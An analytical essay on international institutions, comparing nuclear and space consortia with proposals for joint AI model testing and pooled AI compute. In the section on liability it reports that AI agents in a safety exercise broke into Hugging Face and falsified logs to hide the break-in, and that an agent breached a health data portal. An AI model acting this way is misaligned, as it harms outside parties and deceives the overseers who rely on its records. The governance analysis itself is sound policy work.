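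An autonomous secretariat is the explanation with the most statistical support, from both Gray's work and the finding on staff size. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for example, the agency's staff kept it running by lobbying other governments to increase their pledges. But the space station fits this explanation worst, because it has no secretariat. KEDO's staff also could not have saved the reactors by lobbying other donors, because the project needed American approval for its technology. A strong secretariat probably matters more when the staff do the work themselves than when they depend on components that a sponsor can withhold.

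None of the five theories explains every case, but the exceptions to the theory of mutual dependence suggest a better version of it. A joint body is likely to keep working if a sponsor that leaves would quickly be hurt by leaving, or if the others can carry on without it. The space station meets the first condition and Eurodif met the second. Urenco partly meets both, since a partner that left would put a profitable business at risk, and the others would still have their own plants. KEDO met neither, because the United States lost little that it still wanted when it stopped supporting the reactors, and South Korea could not finish them without American help.

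When each partner in a joint body is irreplaceable, none can leave without ending the project. This discourages them from leaving while they all need the work to continue, but a partner that no longer cares about the work can end it for everyone.

### Limits of the comparison

With only six bodies and five explanations, it is easy to find a pattern that would not hold in a seventh case. These six are also unusually famous. Urenco attracts attention because it lasted and KEDO because it collapsed. A body that did little and faded away would probably leave few records, and proposals that never became bodies are even easier to overlook.

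The statistics cover far more organisations, but mostly of a different kind. The space station has no secretariat, so it does not meet the usual definition of an international organisation, and Urenco and Eurodif are companies. The large datasets also do not distinguish bodies that run a dangerous technology from those that hold conferences about it. The finding that organisations with large secretariats survive may therefore hold for the International Monetary Fund but be of little use to the founders of an enrichment plant.

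It is also hard to tell whether strong rules cause survival, because shared interests may produce both. ITER's members may have accepted strict payment duties because they already wanted the reactor badly. KEDO's founders relied on voluntary contributions partly because Washington never intended to pay for most of the project. If so, ITER's rules would have changed little for KEDO, and its founders might have refused to sign them. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge a similar problem with their own results, since powerful states may give large staffs to the organisations they most want to keep. A large staff would then be as much a sign of support as a cause of survival.

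Congress withheld money from ITER in both 1998 and 2007, but under different rules, and the United States stayed in the project only the second time. This suggests that rules have some effect of their own. However, it is a single comparison, and the other changes between those years all made it easier for the United States to stay.

### The case for easy exit

Strict rules on leaving may stop a body from being founded, an effect that a study of existing bodies cannot show. A government that does not know what its successors will want, or how its partners will behave, has good reason to insist on a way out, especially if the others can outvote it. A state with a veto can block a decision it dislikes, but without one it may have to accept the decision or leave. A body that takes away its sponsors' vetoes may therefore have to make leaving easier.

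The veto arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how much risk of a state refusing to join is worth taking for a more durable body. Suppose four states would certainly create a body in which each has a veto, with a 30% chance of lasting ten years. A version that could survive the loss of one sponsor would have a 72% chance, but some of the four might refuse to join it. The second version is more likely to produce a body that lasts ten years if the chance that all four sign is above about 41%, since 0.41 × 72% is roughly 30%. If the states face shared shocks like those in the example above, the threshold rises to about 70%. Founders who expect the same crisis to drive them apart therefore have less reason to give up their vetoes.

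Making it easy to leave may do less harm than critics fear. Around three-quarters of the organisations in Debre and Dijkstra's sample had rules on withdrawal or amendment, and those with withdrawal clauses were no more likely to end than those without them. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that leaving can also hurt the country that leaves, because other governments and market analysts may trust it less after it abandons a commitment. A credible threat to leave can also win a member better terms. In 2018 the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for itself, and stayed.

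But these findings come mostly from organisations that can manage without one member for a while. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, twice and returned twice, and is due to leave again at the end of 2026. UNESCO can shrink its programmes until a member returns. A half-built reactor, however, deteriorates while its contractors still expect payment, so the project may no longer exist when a sponsor returns ten years later.

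Urenco and ITER compromised by barring withdrawal for the first ten years and allowing it afterwards. This protected the projects while partners had to commit money before seeing results, without asking any government to bind its successors forever. ITER also required a departing member to pay the rest of its construction share. A government can accept such terms more easily if it knows the most it could owe. KEDO's founders could have made a similar promise to finish paying for the first reactor, but Congress would have had to accept in 1995 a commitment it had already made clear it did not want.

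## Joint testing of AI models across states

Partners that quit Urenco or ITER would leave behind plants or parts worth billions, whereas a joint body for testing AI models would own very little. It would need specialists, computers and permission to use the models, and a sponsor could withdraw its share of these within a day.

### What a testing institute does

A government AI testing institute examines advanced models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The staff design tasks, decide which tools the model may use and how long it may work, and score the results. They also try to bypass the safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes in November 2023, and both institutes relied on developers to voluntarily give them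 access to models before release.

Small differences in method can change a result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 10%. Another institute allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the second institute will record a success rate of about 65%. The two governments could then disagree about whether the model is dangerous, although neither has made a mistake.

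Institutes could pool their work in four main ways, which the table lists from least to most revealing.

| What they share | What a rival learns | What it could do with this |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | How the other side runs and scores its tests | Little, though it may notice what the tests would miss |
| Test sets | Which dangers the other side looks for, and in what detail | Train its models to pass, or mine the questions for hazardous knowledge |
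| Staff | Security procedures, working habits and whatever else a visitor sees | Recruit informants or place its own |
| Unreleased models | What the other side's best systems can do, and where their safeguards fail | Exploit the weaknesses, imitate the model or, if it gets the weights, take it |

The order of the last two depends on the terms. A visiting scientist who can walk around an institute might learn about several companies' models, while a tester with remote access to one model can only send it questions and read the answers. But the tester learns what the model can do before the public does, and could use the answers to train another model to imitate it.

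Access to unreleased models is the most valuable thing to share, because testers can find a danger while the developer still has time to fix it. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Those two governments already share some of their most sensitive intelligence, so their joint tests are weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

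A government can test some of a rival's models without trust or cooperation. In 2025 the American institute evaluated publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. But the models were already in use by then, and Beijing could easily dismiss the findings as a competitor's advertising.

### The network that dropped "safety"

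The main attempt at joint testing began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The members described their institutes as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks, and suggest solutions. They founded the network with a mission statement instead of a treaty, so a member could leave without breaking a legal commitment.

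At the launch, the members announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. South Korea pledged over half of it, spread over several years. Otherwise, each member mostly paid for its own staff and tests.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, which tested Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. The exercise covered academic knowledge, command of several languages and the tendency to invent facts, and found that small differences in method could noticeably affect the results. A later exercise in ten languages found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still needed to check scores given by another AI model. In 2025 the institutes moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and looked at data leaks, fraud and hacking. Testers found they had to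 read the record of what an agent did at each step, because its final score could hide a fault in the test.

These exercises revealed few secrets, since they used models that were already public. They were also hard for any government to interrupt, because once an institute has downloaded a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can easily take them back.

Meanwhile, two of the members' own institutes changed their names and priorities. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

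The network also changed its name in December, after a meeting in San Diego. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain is its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British officials called the change a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) notes the emphasis on developing methods of testing and evaluation.

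The network has kept working under its new name. Before a summit in India in early 2026, it set out its members' points of agreement and unresolved questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. According to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the network has since met in Seoul to continue this work and has produced a document on best practice.

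The network removed "safety" from its name when the American government no longer wanted to promote "AI safety". Its joint exercises had been largely about method from the start, and its members still share a practical reason to compare methods, because companies sell the same models in all their countries. A narrower aim may also have made it easier for the United States to keep taking part.

On balance, this looks like adaptation, though with a more modest aim. The ISTC survived Russia's departure in a similar way, by finding work that its remaining members would pay for. But the original aim, set out in the founding statement, was to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and agreeing on how to measure a danger does not oblige anyone to look for it or act on the result. Joint tests of unreleased models for dangerous abilities would be better evidence that the original aim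 survives than another best-practice document.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no joint testing body. Their governments held a round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not turn them into a regular exchange. They tried again in September 2026 through their trade negotiators. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

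Days later, President Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They described the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, covering risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

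The two governments disagree about what the talks are for, and this matters more than the difference in names. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Both governments can accept a bilateral conversation, probably because it commits neither to the other's view of global rules.

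The White House did not say when the US-China communication channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. One likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, possibly in existing AI safety institutions. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thinks the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental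 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A threshold that is too low would force companies to reveal weaknesses in systems that both governments treat as strategic assets, while one that is too high may delay the first message until the other side already suspects an attack. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

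The dialogue itself may come closer to joint testing. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences. Exchanging best practices would be the least revealing kind of sharing.

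Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a written text, later officials have little to enforce or quote.

It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had set it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the exchange cover what developers must do before they release a system.

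The timing was awkward because on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20% rate on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The trade truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January 2027, and China has suspended its ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States only until 27 January. Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks gives it senior officials and regular meetings, but a tariff dispute could interrupt discussions about escaped AI agents.

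### China's own organisation

China has also founded its own organisation, though not specifically for testing. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026). Eight more countries soon joined. In early August, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

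WAICO is outside the UN system, which is in tension with Beijing's position that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Its agreement invokes the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, so China can present WAICO and the UN as complementary. The founding members that Caixin Global names include no country from the 2024 testing network. If WAICO starts testing models, its members could develop methods that the 2024 network does not recognise, and a company might have to satisfy both groups.

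Scientific assessment has connected the two groups better than either institution has. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The United States and China were among about 30 countries that supported the first edition, in January 2025. Press accounts of the second edition, in February 2026, listed China, Britain and the European Union among its backers but reported that the United States had declined to support it. The report was still published, because producing it depended more on experts and published research than on American approval.

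### What rivals can afford to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall and colleagues (2025), considers which work would be safe enough for countries like the United States and China to do together. The paper starts from the fact that researchers in rival countries already cooperate on AI, and that rivals have cooperated on other strategic technologies. It compares four areas:

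- verification, which means ways to check that another party is keeping an agreement;
- protocols, or shared procedures and good practice;
- infrastructure for making AI systems safer;
- evaluations of what models can do.

The paper weighs each area against four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in software that both sides will use.

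Verification and protocols are best suited to joint work. A method for confirming how much computing power a data centre has used, for example, need not make anyone's models more capable, and both sides benefit if it works. Evaluations are harder to share, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. To test whether a model can help to build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like, so a government that shares its test questions may reveal some of what it knows about weapons.

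The argument gives the American and Chinese negotiators a sensible place to start, but its categories are broad, and an evaluation of how well a model translates medical advice is far less sensitive than one about nerve agents. Verification may also be much easier to research together than to use, because using it could mean letting a rival's inspectors or equipment into a data centre.

Governments may also lack the political will to cooperate in areas where a technical analysis finds little danger. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in either position has reason to suspect that safety cooperation will slow it down or help its rival, even in such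 areas.

### When a model passes and then does harm

Suppose a joint body tests a new model and reports no serious danger. A month later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital can sue the criminals if anyone finds them, and might sue the developer. It may also want compensation from the testers, because everyone relied on their judgement.

The existing network would be hard to sue, because it is based on a mission statement and probably has no legal personality. The hospital would have to sue a member government instead, and governments have strong legal protections. American law, for example, generally bars claims for damages over officials' policy judgements. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a family whose child had been infected by a polio vaccine to pursue a claim that regulators had approved it without required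 test data. An institute with strict testing rules might therefore face more legal risk than one with vague guidelines, because a claimant could point to a rule it had broken.

Institutes reduce their liability risk by publishing what they found without certifying a model as safe. A joint body would find this harder if developers needed its approval before release. Its founders could give it immunity and make the developer solely liable, much as nuclear law makes the operator of a plant solely liable. This has some merit because the developer profits from the model and can insure it. But it would leave the testers with no financial reason to be careful, and developers would surely object to bearing all the liability for a model that governments had approved.

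A test can harm outsiders. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Victims of such an incident at least know which company to approach. In a joint exercise this may be less clear, because one institute might write the task and another run the agents, using a model from a company in a third country. A cross-waiver like the space station's would settle claims between the partners but would not help an outsider who was harmed.

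One workable rule would make the host institute, which runs the agents, pay for all outside damage and then let it recover equal shares from its partners. If four institutes take part and the damage comes to $40 million, the victim makes one claim, the host pays it, and the other three owe the host $10 million each. As with KEDO's indemnity, the weakness is that the partners might refuse to pay once they had quarrelled. They could avoid this by paying a deposit before the test.

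Falsified logs would make any such rule harder to apply, because the victim has to show whose agents caused the damage. The host would need to give a partner a copy of its records and store the originals where the agents cannot alter them. The records could also help reassure a rival. If agents from an American test broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would first want to know whether it was under attack, and a phone call from Washington would be more convincing with the records to support it.

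### Which of KEDO's weaknesses return

Like KEDO, a testing network depends on its sponsors' continued consent. A government could end joint testing by telling its institute to skip meetings, or by asking a developer to close the testers' accounts. The developer might also close them without being asked, citing security or a legal dispute, and nobody would have to announce that the partnership had ended.

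Disputes over other subjects could have the same effect. Tariffs could disrupt the dialogue between the United States and China, much as North Korea's 1998 missile launch disrupted KEDO. Technical staff could agree on how many attempts a model gets at a task, but they could not resolve a trade war, just as KEDO's staff could not resolve the enrichment dispute.

Most of KEDO's financial problems do not apply to joint testing. An abandoned testing project leaves little debt and no half-built reactor, and each side keeps the methods it has learned. Members could also stop for two years and start again without any physical structure having deteriorated. A testing network also has no recipient like North Korea, whose breach of a bargain could turn the sponsors against the work.

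A partner that returns to joint testing after six months can attend the next meeting, but it cannot recover the chance to test the models it missed before their release. The public may have been using them for most of that time. The loss would also be easier to overlook than KEDO's unfinished power station, because a government shut out of testing may not know which dangerous abilities it failed to discover.

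Shared methods are likely to survive a dispute between members, because those who remain can carry on without whoever leaves. Access to unreleased models is much less likely to survive one, because only the governments and companies that have the models can provide it. Each side could offer a model for testing at the same time, so that a side that withdrew access to its own model would lose access to the other's. But the side with the better models, currently probably the United States, would reveal more than it learned.

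## Proposals to pool AI compute across states

A joint data centre would again require expensive shared equipment, which a testing network can do without. Whoever controls the site would also be tempted to use its chips to train a model for one government rather than for all four.

### What Europe already shares

European governments already own supercomputers together. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys the machines, and a computing centre in an EU country runs each one. Under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, the EU offers up to €3.08 billion if the participating states at least match it.

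EuroHPC divides computing time among its funders in proportion to what they pay. It owns the largest machines, and the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running them. If the EU pays half, it can give half of the computing time to researchers and companies across the participating countries. The host country, alone or with partners, pays the rest and keeps the remaining time.

The EU also holds half the votes on the governing board. When the board chooses a machine's supplier or transfers ownership of the machine, the governments paying for it divide the other half in proportion to their contributions. Such a decision needs 75% of all votes, so a government that has not paid cannot block it. A member can leave on six months' notice and owes only what EuroHPC approved or incurred before it left. After at least five years, the board can transfer a large machine to its host, which must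 pay the machine's remaining value.

Disputes over a hosting agreement go to the EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings are binding in the EU member states where all the hosts are located. The United States and China have no such court in common.

A 2024 amendment let EuroHPC run "AI factories" with up to 25,000 advanced processors each, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The proposal would add "gigafactories", which would be large enough to develop, train and run very large models, according to a draft definition on EU Monitor.

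Switzerland belonged to EuroHPC in 2019 and 2020 and helped to buy LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, according to e2-news' *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland*. In 2021 its talks with the EU on a general institutional agreement deadlocked. The EU then denied it associated status in the main research programmes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *EU programmes* (2025). EuroHPC's new regulation had made Swiss membership conditional on that status, so Switzerland lost its seat because of a dispute unrelated to computing.

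Switzerland kept some of its rights in EuroHPC. Former members that had helped pay for EuroHPC's first machines kept their votes on decisions about them. Researchers in countries associated with the EU's previous research programme, as Switzerland had been, also kept access to the EU's share of those machines. Swiss organisations became eligible for new EuroHPC calls in March 2025, according to *Digital Europe Programme*, a page by the Swiss research ministry (SERI). That November, Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement that restored Switzerland's associated status, backdated to January (SERI's *Status update* (2025)). In 2026 EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* listed a Swiss representative.

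Britain spent three years outside the EU's research programme after its vote to leave the EU, according to *UK joins European supercomputing initiative* (2024). It returned in 2023, which gave its researchers access to EuroHPC's supercomputers, and joined EuroHPC in May 2024. But British organisations could not receive EuroHPC grants from programmes that Britain did not pay into, according to the UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* (2024).

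Both countries remained close partners of the EU, and EuroHPC could manage without them. The case is good evidence that friendly states that pool compute can readmit one another after a quarrel, but it offers little evidence about how rivals would behave.

### Who would join, and who would decide

The wider proposals aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines this as AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The note, which its author calls work in progress, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" that would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

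*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025; Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) sets out a plan for "bridge powers", mid-sized countries that have good researchers and some computing capacity but cannot compete alone. The plan leaves out both AI superpowers, the United States and China. By the paper's figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%.

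| | Intelsat for AGI | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders; others, including China, can buy in | Bridge powers, without the United States or China |
| Votes | United States 52%, other founders 15% in total | Left to the founders |
| Location of compute | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | A few core sites, linked to other centres |
| Control of weights | Encrypted and divided; two-thirds of founders must agree to unlock them | Founders choose between licensing, central operation and open release |
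| Exit terms | None in the draft treaty | None |

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold a 52% share and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, but shares they bought would carry no votes. If they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 68% of the votes, which is enough to meet the two-thirds threshold alone. Only the need for the founders' agreement would then restrain it, and the attached draft treaty omits that requirement.

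As a cruder safeguard for the partners, the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each leader could use them alone, each state would have a veto like the one in KEDO, but enforced through hardware.

The Oxford blueprint has a different weakness. It acknowledges that the project would need advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. The United States would then be a sponsor state in practice, even without a seat on the board, because it could stop the work by refusing export licences. South Korea faced a similar constraint at KEDO, where it could pay for the reactors but could not finish them without American approval.

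Costs are also rising fast. The blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will grow from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though it warns that its method is unreliable. Abecassis and colleagues think the partners could spend less than the leaders by betting on new techniques, citing DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as examples. That may get them close to the best models, but staying close for ten years would be harder.

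"CERN for AI" is a looser label for plans to build a large public laboratory, usually in Europe and open to friendly countries. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used the comparison for the gigafactories in February 2025. CERN gives each member state one vote, publishes its results and avoids military work. An AI laboratory could easily copy the voting rule, but it could not safely publish the weights of a dangerous model. It would have to decide who may hold them, which CERN has never had to do.

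The most ambitious plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Only this closed, highly secure body would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal sets aside the question of whether governments would agree to this.

Of these plans, only MAGIC needs both the United States and China from the start, because a worldwide moratorium would achieve little without either. Forethought presumes that the United States would reject China as a founder, so it invites China to join later. China would then have to buy a minority stake in an American-led project and stop training its largest models independently. If it refused and kept training them, members would cut it off from AI-related trade. The most likely result is a bloc of American allies competing with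 China.

No government is known to have adopted either Forethought's plan or MAGIC. The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China covered talks and an incident channel. President Trump's hostility to global regulation makes anything like MAGIC unlikely for now.

### Intelsat as a precedent

Forethought's model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded in 1964. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) recounts its history and argues that it is in some respects a better model for AI than CERN, because satellites were commercially as well as strategically valuable.

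Members invested in Intelsat, paid to use its satellites and received a return on their capital. Their votes depended on their expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' votes guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5%.

At Intelsat, fourteen types of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever. Members seldom needed the rule, since they made most decisions unanimously. At KEDO, by contrast, a disagreement stopped the work.

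Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up. The best reason to take this precedent seriously is that the United States accepted a loss of control that few dominant sponsors accept.

But Intelsat did not have to keep rival states working together. The Soviet Union was not a member, and the United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it feared the Soviets would delay them. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a competing system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Armed forces also built separate satellites for their secret communications, so Intelsat's members could share a commercial network without sharing their most sensitive technology.

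Competition eventually weakened support for Intelsat. National and regional satellite systems took some of its business, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took its ordinary telephone traffic. Intelsat had to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination then forced it to make the same cuts in poor ones. The Cold War was over, so the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win friends. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

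Intelsat lasted an impressive 37 years as an intergovernmental organization, reached global coverage within the first five, and then continued as a company. Like Urenco, it had its own income. The intergovernmental arrangement ended mainly because members could get the service elsewhere.

Intelsat's history supports a narrower claim than Forethought needs, which is that a dominant state can share a valuable technology with its allies and do so quickly. The founders took only two years to go from an American law to a signed agreement. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted a weak position because the founders had promised to renegotiate later, when the Europeans expected to be stronger.

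Forethought's draft borrows the idea of a temporary first agreement, which would be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI greatly increased the leader's advantage, the other members would be renegotiating when they were weakest. Hadshar concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its lead to grow.

### Why a data centre is not a reactor

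KEDO's sponsors could abandon the Kumho site knowing that North Korea had about a third of a power station and no fuel. Sponsors who abandoned a joint AI project at almost any point after it opened would leave something usable behind.

A member that leaves could take a copy of the weights and run the model as soon as it has enough chips, whereas Pakistan needed years to build centrifuges from Khan's stolen designs. The remaining members might not notice the theft, because they would still have their own copy.

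AI chips lose their value quickly. The Oxford blueprint projects that the cost of the leading AI chip cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. The 2025 cluster would then have cost about 15% as much as the leading one. France and Iran argued over Eurodif's money for more than a decade, and the plant was still enriching uranium when they settled. If a dispute over a shared data centre lasted that long, its chips would be obsolete by the time it was settled.

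The state that hosts a shared data centre has physical control of it, as France did of the Eurodif plant. The host can cut off the electricity, bar foreign users or seize the machines. KEDO could have withheld fuel from a finished reactor, but a data centre needs only power, cooling and maintenance, most of which the host can supply. The other partners' main leverage would be over spare parts and the next generation of chips.

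Timing may matter most. Forethought thinks that having even a few months to pause at the critical stage of AI development could be hugely valuable. A government might value a few months' lead over its partners just as highly. Partners in nuclear projects tended to leave when a project disappointed them or they no longer needed it, but an AI partner might have most reason to leave just after a breakthrough.

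### A host that changes its policy

Suppose states A, B, C and D build a data centre in A for $12 billion. Each pays $3 billion and receives a quarter of the computing time. The chips cost $9 billion and lose a fifth of their original price each year, while the buildings and power equipment cost $3 billion and hold their value. By the end of year two, the partners have trained a powerful model. Each stores an encrypted copy and one part of the key, and unlocking the model requires any three of the four parts.

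At the start of year three, State A's new government declares the data centre vital to national security. It reserves the chips for its own agencies and sends the foreign staff home, but does not withdraw from the agreement.

| State | Keeps | Loses | Can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the host | The data centre and the running model | Its partners' money, staff and parts | Little, though it may argue that national security excuses it |
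| B, which has large data centres | A copy it can run at home, if two others help unlock it | Its computing time in A | Its share of the assets, and damages for lost time |
| C, which has none | The same copy, but it must rent chips to run it | Its computing time in A | The same as B |
| D, which makes parts for the chips | The same copy, and the power to stop supplying A | Its computing time and a customer | The same as B |

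The chips are now worth $5.4 billion, so the whole site is worth $8.4 billion and each partner's share $2.1 billion. If arbitrators take five years and value the site on the day they rule, the chips will be worth nothing and each share will have fallen to $750 million. The founding agreement should therefore specify the valuation date, which makes a difference of $1.35 billion to each of A's partners.

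A might not pay anyway. The French companies in Eurodif had security for their claims against Iran because France owed Iran money that a court could freeze. B, C and D have no such security unless A has paid a deposit abroad or owns commercial property there.

The model is also less secure than it appears in the table. B, C and D can unlock their copies if they stay united. But if D sides with A in return for computing time, each camp holds two parts of the key, which is too few to open a stored copy. The two loyal partners, B and C, could then not use the model, while A might still be able to, because it was already running on A's machines when A expelled the others.

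### Six remedies and their weaknesses

The partners could divide the chips among several countries so that no host controls them all. If the four states had built equal sites, A could have seized only a quarter of the chips. Splitting the chips reduces performance somewhat, because training works best with many chips close together, and each extra site gives thieves another way in. Forethought's version would also leave the United States with half the compute, which might be enough for it to continue alone.

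Dividing the key to the weights protects stored copies well. In the simplest method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder learns nothing about the key, but any two holders can work out the line and recover it. Using a curve that takes six points to determine would let any six of nine founders recover the key, but no fewer.

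Six founders could then unlock the weights without American consent, which Washington might reject, and any four could keep them locked. The greater weakness is that ordinary computers must decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the machines may be able to copy it then. Forethought proposes the division only if it is technically feasible.

A prepaid fund would have helped KEDO, whose sponsors had to agree on funding every year. A similar fund would stop a legislature from halting an AI project just by failing to vote. But the blueprint's projected costs grow so quickly that the money for a leading training run in 2025 would cover only about 7% of one in 2028. The fund would keep existing machines running, and the partners would still have to agree on funding for each new generation.

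Exit penalties work only if they exceed what a member expects to gain by leaving. Suppose leaving costs $10 billion, and a government sees a one-in-five chance that a six-month lead will be worth $100 billion. Its expected gain is $20 billion, so it leaves. A penalty above $20 billion might deter it from leaving, but might also discourage it from joining. The partners would need to hold the money in advance, because a government that has just seized a data centre is unlikely to pay.

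The founders could instead agree that everyone will delete the weights if the project breaks up. This would reassure a member that fears being the only one left without the model. But nobody can prove that no hidden copy exists, so a dishonest member could keep the model after the honest ones had deleted it. Members could probably enforce deletion only if the weights had never left a few closely watched sites.

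Outside inspectors could check that the host gives all members their computing time and does not train secret models. Bucknall and colleagues found that work on methods for such checks is among the safer forms of cooperation between rivals. Inspectors can warn of a violation, but they cannot stop the host from acting, and the host can expel them, as North Korea did in 2002. An AI model might cause harm very soon after the warning.

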